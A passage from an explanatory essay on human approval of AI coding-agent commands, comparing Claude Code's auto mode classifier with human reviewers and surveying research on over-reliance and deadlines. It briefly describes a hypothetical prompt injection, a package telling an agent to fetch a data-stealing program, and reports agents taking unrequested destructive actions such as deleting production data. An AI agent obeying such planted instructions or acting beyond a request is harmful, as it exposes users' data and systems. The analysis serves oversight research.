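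Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents can run for hours without stopping. It reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The company commissioned the study and published the results itself, without listing the commands. This falls short of the public review that Green has in mind, but it is more direct evidence than most oversight policies have. The developer Simon Willison, writing the next day, accepted that constant approvals don't keep people safe but pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate finding that auto mode had resisted all 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions.

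His example of an attack that might still work is a software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals data. Like `npm test`, the command gives little sign of what it will run, and a human reviewer would have the same difficulty with it.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the automated check refused safe commands in the experiment, so nobody can calculate directly from the study how well either one distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

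Figures from other sources allow a rough estimate. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts for single actions. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor. The automated check would have to block about two-thirds of safe commands before its d′ fell that low, and in March it blocked only 0.4% of them in employees' sessions. Needless blocks are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gap between the check and the testers, though they could still make the check annoying or burdensome to use.

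Clearly dangerous commands are also the easy cases. A deletion is harder to judge when it would be fine for the old test folder but disastrous for the shared one, because the user knows which folder they meant and the classifier has to infer it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test built from deliberately ambiguous requests, found that an earlier version of auto mode missed most unauthorised actions and blocked many safe ones.

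### What happens in real sessions

Many users have stopped seeing prompts at all, although defenders of human approval sometimes compare the automated check with a programmer who reads every prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For these people, auto mode adds scrutiny because it sets aside their broadest rules while it is on.

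Switching off routine prompts is better evidence against them than the 97% approval rate, because a user who switches them off has plainly stopped reviewing. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions, which suggests that they don't approve everything by habit. Plans and single commands differ in too many ways for the comparison to show much more than that.

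Anthropic also compared harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

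Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised comparison, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. One of them, Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more production-level harm even if manual approval prevents some of it.

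The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 were seriously harmful, and all 63 were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the seriously harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, many for harmless reasons, the share would be 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic would need to publish the rate of harm across all sessions to rule this out.

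The lower figure for auto mode could also understate its advantage. An agent in auto mode works for longer between interruptions and may do more in a session, which gives it more chances to cause harm. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's view that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but it cannot show how much of the difference the mode caused.

Vorwerck adds that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but a count of blocks has the same weakness as a count of approvals.

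### The approvals that stay with people

Even Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully. Customers also limit what they leave to the agent. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

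People in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice to leave the most dangerous decisions to people still makes sense if reviewing a few prompts carefully is very different from reviewing many out of habit. That is plausible, particularly when the reviewer knows the system and will have to repair it. But the experiment included no such reviewers, so it does not show how much better they would do.

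Removing routine prompts also changes the ones that remain. When auto mode stops because the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as unsafe, the person has to take over a session they may not have followed for hours. They will have fewer prompts to read than before, but they may also know less about what the agent was doing.

Moving the decision to software also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck. An approval prompt at least showed the programmer the command, but in auto mode the programmer may have to answer for a command that the classifier allowed and they never saw. This makes the misplaced blame that Green described harder to avoid.

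## The case that accepting quickly is often right

Accepting quickly is often a sensible use of time, though people who want better approval screens and people who want software to do the approving both tend to treat it as a failure. A programmer who opened the script behind `npm test` at each of two hundred prompts could spend hours confirming that nothing had changed. If the script is almost always harmless, a glance may be enough.

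Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used this idea to explain over-reliance. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking advice, or of doing the task themselves, against what they gain from a right answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but carries some risk of error. If they are right, people should accept wrong advice less often when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable. Their account could also explain why forcing functions such as the 30-second wait reduce over-reliance, since these make it harder to accept quickly.

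### Checking when it is easy or pays well

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

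In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer than people who saw only the exit. Written directions were harder to follow and worked no better than showing the exit alone. In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

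In another of the experiments, 114 people solved half of their mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger.

These results help explain why the written explanations in earlier experiments persuaded people without informing them. Readers can trace a route through a maze, but a paragraph defending a prediction about a student's grades gives them little to check. The closest equivalent to the route on an approval prompt would be showing the script that `npm test` runs, or any changes to it since the last approval. The blue highlighting is harder to copy, because a system that could mark its own mistakes so reliably could avoid making them.

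Research on chatbots supports the same conclusion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews studies of how people check AI answers, finds that features that make checking easier, such as cited sources, have more reliable effects than general warnings about errors. But an easy check can also be a poor one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet over-reliance persisted. Some participants tried to check an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it.

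The evidence that higher stakes lead to better checking is mixed. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group was told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, and the other that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50. With the AI's help, the higher-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis but accepted more wrong advice, and was no more accurate overall.

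The study was small, and both groups rated the task as about equally important, so the stakes may not have felt very different. Still, the results could plausibly conflict with the maze results because people can find out whether a route is right by tracing it, but may be just as uncertain after studying one of Johnson's pictures for longer. Johnson suggests that uncertain people under pressure may defer to the AI.

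### A rule for when to check

A simple rule captures the trade-off. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, running a dangerous command costs $5,000, and each check takes $1 of the reviewer's time. If checking catches half of the dangerous commands, each check prevents an average loss of $2.50 (0.001 × 0.5 × $5,000), which is more than it costs. If checking catches only 13.6% of them, the share that testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped, each check prevents an average loss of $0.68, which is less than it costs. With these figures, checking has to catch at least 20% of dangerous commands to pay for itself.

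A deadline can make a careful check no longer worth doing. It raises c, the burden of the check, because a minute spent on one prompt leaves less time for urgent work. It also lowers d, the chance that the check reveals an error, because the reviewer may have time to read the command but not to open the script behind it. The last row of the table assumes that a deadline doubles c and halves d.

| Kind of check | d | c | Average loss prevented | Net value |
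|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no deadline | 0.5 | $1 | $2.50 | +$1.50 |
| As effective as the testers | 0.136 | $1 | $0.68 | −$0.32 |
| Hurried by a deadline | 0.25 | $2 | $1.25 | −$0.75 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to engage with explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In terms of the rule, they wanted a good estimate of p so they could decide whether to rely on the tool at all. When an aid is reliable, time pressure that pushes people to follow it can improve their decisions.

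But the testers' 13.6% is a doubtful estimate of d because it counts everyone who saw a dangerous command, including people who clicked without reading. If about a quarter of the testers read the command properly and half of those recognised the danger, the overall catch rate would be close to 13.6%, even though d was 0.5 for those who checked. Using the catch rate to argue that checking is pointless could therefore be circular, since the rate may be low because people didn't check.

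The rule also leaves out the harm from false alarms. If checking leads a reviewer to refuse many safe commands, it has to prevent a larger loss to be worthwhile.

### When people and AI do worse together

If human intervention often makes a good system's decisions worse, the case for accepting its advice is stronger. The broadest evidence on this comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed.

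Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores. A negative number means the combination did worse than the better of the two.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
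|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The losses were in decision tasks, which made up about 85% of the results. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing text, was not significantly different from zero but was significantly better than the result for decisions. Approval prompts are decision tasks, so the loss is the relevant result for them.

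Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

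*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses caused by poor discrimination between good and bad advice from those caused by accepting advice too often or too rarely. In another experiment on fake hotel reviews, always following the AI would have beaten the participants' own decisions. In an experiment with law school admission questions, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, though they accepted somewhat too much advice. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from poor discrimination, so telling those participants to be more sceptical or more trusting would have achieved little.

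The pattern may be shifting as AI systems and experiments change. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the same research, reports a larger average loss (−0.35) across 171 results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than the model alone. The study attributes this to people questioning the model and checking for errors rather than passively accepting its answers.

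The research supports quick acceptance mainly for decisions that the AI makes better than the reviewer. But most of these experiments measured average performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even when the AI is more accurate on average, a human reviewer may still be worthwhile if they prevent a few very serious errors.

### Reviewers often don't know the odds

The rule requires an estimate of how often the advice is wrong, and reviewers seldom have a good one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people made decisions with AI. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong may have been reasonable given what the person knew.

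This partly defends people whom researchers have called biased. But it also weakens the claim that they accepted quickly because of a sensible calculation, since they lacked the figures to make one.

Experience is a poor substitute when failures are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer has about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500 prompts. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance is about 95%. A reviewer who has seen 500 harmless commands can't easily tell which rate applies, yet at d = 0.5 the check is worth $2.50 at the first rate and 25 cents at the second. The reviewer may also never learn that an approved command did harm, for example by quietly copying a password.

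In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants in any condition whether answers were correct. Among results where participants saw AI explanations, human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone when participants also got this feedback (g = 0.30), and to do worse than it when they didn't (g = −0.31). The 0.30 estimate is uncertain, and no study randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between studies may explain the gap. But it is plausible that people use advice better once they can learn when it fails.

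People can also misjudge how long a task will take. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual times on 24 short tasks in a study of 1,237 people. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than people expected. Using AI also felt easier, even when it saved no time. The study did not measure the time or effort needed to check advice, but its results give reason to doubt that people's sense of effort reliably indicates how much time a choice will save.

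### When someone else bears the loss

Even a reviewer who knows the odds may make a choice that is bad for others. In the earlier example, a careful check costs $1 and saves an average of $2.50. If the employer bears most of the $5,000 loss and the reviewer bears only $500 of it, the check saves the reviewer an average of just 25 cents, so skipping it is reasonable for the reviewer but costly for the employer. When the loss falls on customers whose data the command exposes, the reviewer and the employer may both have too little reason to check.

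*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a related conflict mathematically. In its model, a person who trusts the AI accepts its answer when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

If a right answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $1, and working out the answer takes 20 cents' worth of effort, the last term is 0.10. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone will therefore accept advice from an AI that is right only 80% of the time. The proposed remedy is a bonus for deciding independently, but this could also reward people for redoing work the AI had already done correctly.

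Paying for good results becomes harder as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses Bastani and Cachon's finding that, under some payment schemes, the cost of keeping people working rises rapidly with the AI's accuracy. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for every prompt that ends without harm. With one dangerous command in 1,000 and a d of 0.5, checking raises the reviewer's chance of getting the bonus from 99.9% to 99.95%. The bonus would have to be $2,000 to make a $1 check worthwhile, and the employer would pay it almost every time.

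Paying $2,000 only when the reviewer catches a dangerous command would cost the employer far less, about $1 per prompt. But the reviewer would check an average of about 2,000 prompts for each payment. Planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for monitoring reviewers, could make rewards more frequent.

An employer who hires someone to catch rare failures has already decided that checking is worth the time. The rule can still help the employer decide which commands need a careful check, since a deletion on a live database has a much larger L than a routine test. But once a command is on that list, a reviewer who approves it quickly is saving time that the employer wanted spent on checking.

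## Do deadlines make people accept more AI advice?

In laboratory experiments, deadlines mostly make people accept more AI advice when they see it before forming their own view. This would make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake, because a deadline leaves less time to check. The effect is less consistent when people answer first and see the advice afterwards, and less time can make them follow the advice less. Whether accepting more advice is harmful depends on how often the advice is wrong.

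### Hurrying with a reliable aid

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

Time pressure can improve people's performance because people with plenty of time often overrule a good aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid and did at least as well as it did. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might correct under-reliance, but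 Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

A formula from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, helps explain why reliability matters so much. For a choice between two answers, it amounts to

accuracy = r × P(accept, if the advice is right) + (1 − r) × P(reject, if the advice is wrong)

where r is the share of advice that is right. Suppose a deadline raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and cuts rejection of wrong advice from 67% to 48%.

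| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without the deadline | Accuracy with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| 66% | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 79.4% | 87.9% |

With the most reliable aid, the deadline raises accuracy by more than eight points. It also leads people to accept more wrong suggestions, from about 17 to 26 per 1,000 decisions. If accepting wrong advice can destroy a database and rejecting right advice only wastes a minute, the deadline could do harm even though accuracy improves.

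At least one experiment found no sign that hurried people rely more on an aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 people had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in each X-ray image of a bag. They searched by moving a small window over the image. For half of the bags, they also saw a verdict from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5 seconds.

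Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier studies used much tighter deadlines, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. Their own participants were also slightly more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had good reason not to depend on it. The accuracy explanation fits participants who had 10 seconds better than those who had 5, whose average accuracy had fallen just below the aid's.

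The hurried group missed more weapons, perhaps partly because running out of time counted as answering "no threat". A deadline with this default can therefore produce wrong acceptances without changing anyone's opinion of the advice.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) describe another luggage-screening study, which allowed people 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. When the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, the shorter limit made them less accurate whether or not they had the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance only among people working without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either case.

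### Puzzles with and without a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) directly compared advice-first and judgement-first designs. Participants played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out which medicines would treat them. The best medicine earned one point, and an acceptable one that treated fewer symptoms earned half a point.

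A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a symptom as its reason, and people could check that reason against the rules. The researchers counted over-reliance whenever someone gave the AI's answer and that answer was not the best one. Their measure therefore includes choosing a medicine that would have worked, as well as choosing a wrong one.

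The time limits were soft, so people could still answer after time ran out. A clock counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, and in the judgement-first design people had another 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the advice. The numbers turned orange, then red, and then went below zero. Another clock showed how much of the session remained.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in every other shift. Over-reliance in the advice-first group was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison was poor because people who had worked one timed shift kept up their pace after the timers disappeared. People might also keep rushing after a busy hour, although this experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

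In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 new participants either timers throughout a 20-minute session or no timers. Participants in the mixed group saw advice before answering, after a first answer, or not at all, chosen at random for each puzzle. Each cell in the table gives the result without timers, then with them.

| Design | Over-reliance | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
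|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Advice-first | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| Judgement-first | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
| Mixed | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |

The 18-point rise in the advice-first group was statistically significant, while the researchers describe the 8-point rise in the judgement-first group as marginal. This is weak evidence that judging first protects people from the effects of a deadline, because the uncertainty in the group averages is large enough for chance to explain the 10-point difference between the two rises. The experiment does show that, among people with timers, the advice-first group over-relied more than the judgement-first group.

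Over-reliance rose much more than scores fell, partly because most recommendations were good and a merely acceptable one still earned half a point. The timers reduced accuracy by 15 points for people without AI and by 3 points for people with AI advice, so the advice offset much of the effect of time pressure.

The timers also increased how much people got done. At the average speeds in the table, someone in the advice-first group would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. They would earn roughly 22 points instead of 12, but lose about 8 points to mistakes instead of 4. An emergency department with a long queue might accept that tradeoff, but it would be a bad one for somebody approving deletions, because making more decisions doesn't make up for twice as many mistakes.

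In the mixed group, over-reliance did not rise with timers. Without timers, people in this group over-relied on advice-first puzzles more than people who always saw advice first. This is a known "scarcity effect", in which people rely more on help that they get only some of the time. With timers, the two groups did not differ significantly. Scarcity and time pressure may each make people rely more on the advice without their effects adding together.

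### Too little time to move away from the advice

Swaroop and colleagues attribute their results to anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to the first one they see. In one common account, people start from that first answer and adjust away from it as they think. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop at the first answer that seems plausible. A deadline makes them stop sooner, which leaves them closer to the AI's answer.

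Rastogi and colleagues tested this by varying the time limit within each person's session. They trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, based on ten facts about the student, such as past failures and absences. The participants then made 36 predictions with an AI's answer on the screen. The predictions were grouped into blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per prediction. Participants could not move on until the time was up, so a longer limit also meant a longer wait, similar to the 30-second delay in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

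In eight of the cases, the researchers showed participants the opposite of a correct AI prediction. They chose cases of medium difficulty, on which trained participants had a fair chance of noticing the error. People rejected these wrong answers 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25 seconds. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore helped them reject the planted errors without making them noticeably more likely to disagree with the AI on other cases.

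The study had few participants and few planted errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results are consistent with 15 extra seconds raising the rejection rate by anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the answers they saw in this part of the experiment were right, so some of their agreement may have been a reasonable response to false information.

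A mathematical model in the same paper helps separate the possible causes. If a person has no prior reason to favour either answer, it implies that they accept the advice when

(odds that the AI is right)^β ÷ (odds against its answer from the case itself)^α > 1

Someone who weighs everything correctly has α and β both equal to 1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the odds in its favour are about 5.7 to 1. If the facts of the case favour the other answer by 8 to 1, the combined odds that the AI is right are 5.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.7 to 1, so the person should reject the advice. The person would accept it after giving the AI too much weight (β = 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.7) or taking in only part of the case (α = 0.5, which raises them to 2.0).

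Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as giving the AI too much weight, but their results would look the same if hurried people hadn't finished reading. The difference matters because more time should help people who are still reading, but may do little for those who have read everything and defer to the AI anyway.

The researchers think people who adjust too little are sensibly giving up accuracy to save time, rather than being careless. This is close to the argument that accepting quickly is often right. It also means that whoever sets the deadline is partly responsible for the errors it produces.

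### Less time before the advice or after it

In a judgement-first design, people give their own answer before they see the AI's suggestion, and a deadline can shorten either stage. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each stage separately in a spatial reasoning task and a counting task. Shortening the time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. When people had less time to consider the AI's suggestion, they were less likely to follow it.

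This looks like the opposite of what Swaroop and colleagues found with advice-first screens, but both results could occur because people in a hurry take the quickest way to finish. That means accepting the advice if they see it first, or keeping their own answer if they have already given one. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that people generally stuck to their first responses.

Shortening only the first stage should then have a different effect, because people have a weaker answer to defend. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and answered again, with no time limit on either response. The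 researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of the pairs.

The figures for first answers in the table follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Time to see the faces | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

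People changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for less time. With less time, they made more wrong first answers and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. This may explain the extra changes, even if people were no more willing to defer to the system. For every 100 wrong first answers, people changed about 48 answers at 2 seconds and about 46 at 10 seconds. This rough comparison ignores the few pairs that the system got wrong, but it suggests that time pressure mainly damaged people's own judgement.

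Less viewing time also did not significantly increase how many of the system's errors people accepted. But the system made only two errors in each time condition, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. On those face pairs, participants' accuracy fell after they saw the system's verdict, by 44% of its starting value in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces found a difference in the same direction, which was also not significant.

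Participants also could not check the system's answer, because the faces were no longer visible. Following a system that is right 92% of the time makes sense when the alternative is relying on the memory of a two-second glance. But participants were still much less accurate than the system at every viewing time, because they overruled it too often when it was right.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

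Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment is unusual because it tested people on work from their own profession. In both sessions, the 28 participants estimated tumour cells, with a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The session with the AI's figure worked much like an advice-first design because it was two weeks apart from the unaided session.

Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about whether the tumour cells reached 25% equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. With so few cases, the true rate could still be about four percentage points higher with the countdown. In these cases, estimates made with the countdown were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it, but the errors varied so much that this difference could also be due to chance.

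Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1 by how far people moved towards its figure, rose from 0.49 to 0.55. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the same experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), estimates that people's final answers gave almost equal weight to the AI's figure and their own earlier estimate, and that the AI's figure counted for more under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did people who had been more confident when working alone.

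Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the AI, but people who ignored the AI completely could produce some of the same pattern. Their later estimates would still tend to resemble the AI's figure because both track the true percentage. And if a countdown made their earlier estimates less accurate, those estimates would be less predictive of the later ones, so the calculation would give more weight to the AI.

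The advice was still useful. The countdown raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with AI.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of these participants, looked at cases in which the AI's figure was close to a person's own mistaken estimate. People followed the AI more in those cases, as if it had confirmed their view. Time pressure weakened this tendency but raised reliance overall. Perhaps hurried people paid less attention to whether the AI agreed with them.

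### When hurry makes people worse at judging advice

A deadline can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad, without making them more willing to accept it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found signs of this in a task where 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answers. They earned 50 cents for each right answer, but for some reviews only if they answered within 30 seconds.

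One group of participants saw only the AI's verdict, one also saw the words that had influenced the verdict, and one saw a written explanation from ChatGPT. The time limit harmed decisions most in the group with written explanations. Its members became less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice and less likely to keep a right answer after bad advice. If they had simply become more willing to follow the AI, they should have corrected more of their mistakes.

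Haduong and Smith nevertheless conclude that stress led people to rely on the AI more. One participant did describe the timed reviews that way: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But the combined results look more like people became worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They had little basis for doing so, since human judges get only about 55% of such reviews right, and the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time.

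People spent about 20 seconds on each review with a deadline, compared with 30 seconds without one. The researchers take this as evidence of needless rushing, because people could have used 10 seconds more. But if untimed reviews average 30 seconds, many must take longer, and a deadline that cut those short would lower the average even if people didn't rush the rest.

For another set of reviews, participants lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but were hardly any more accurate at spotting fake reviews.

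Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether showing people more about how a system reached its advice helps when they are rushed. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation, much as they would at an approval prompt, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. According to Salatino and colleagues, they also caught fewer of the system's errors.

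More transparency helped people use the advice accurately, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process even very transparent information. A designer could still have good reason to add the information, but not as a substitute for giving people more time.

In the experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, an attack would eliminate enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants attacked in about 60% of these harder cases.

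The researchers expected people to rely on the AI more when they had less time, but they report no effect of either the deadline or the AI on how often people attacked. They don't report how often participants followed the advice, or how often it was wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether over-reliance rose. Both the AI and the shorter deadline made people feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility ratings were 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. The drop under time pressure was clearest in the morally difficult cases. These changes are small, but they are a concern for anyone who relies on human approval to keep a person accountable.

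### Giving more time to the decisions that need it

Deadlines affect some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who over-relied more on the AI and those who over-relied less, and found that behaviour in one half of a session predicted behaviour in the other. They then looked at how people in the mixed group handled hard puzzles with the timers on. Those who over-relied more were 55% accurate when the advice came first and 70% accurate when they made their own judgement first, though that took them longer. The others were about equally accurate with both designs and were faster when the advice came first.

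A system could therefore watch how someone responds to advice for a few minutes, then slow down only the people who follow it too readily, and only on hard cases. This would take much less time than slowing everyone down. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and the 15-point gain probably rests on only a couple of dozen people. A proper test would be an experiment that assigned designs to people based on their early responses to advice.

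Longer decisions aren't always better. In Johnson's study of diagnoses with higher and lower stakes, participants set their own pace. When people in the lower-stakes group disagreed with the AI, those who took longer were more likely to stick to their own answer, whether or not it was right. In the higher-stakes group, the estimates imply that taking longer was almost unrelated to rejecting wrong advice.

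Rastogi and colleagues propose dividing a fixed amount of time according to how sure the AI is. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes for 100 decisions, or 18 seconds each, and the AI is unsure about 20 of them. If the reviewer spends 10 seconds on each of the other 80, 50 seconds remain for each doubtful case. The researchers prove that giving doubtful cases as much time as possible is the best policy if extra time never reduces accuracy on those cases and never improves it on the rest.

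Another experiment gave people 25 seconds for cases where the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for the others. People rejected more wrong advice on the 25-second cases when the screen also showed how sure the AI was, but overall accuracy was about the same as with the other time splits tested. Dividing time this way offers no protection when the AI is sure of a wrong answer, because the reviewer gets only 10 seconds for those cases.

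## When the clock is set by the system or the workplace

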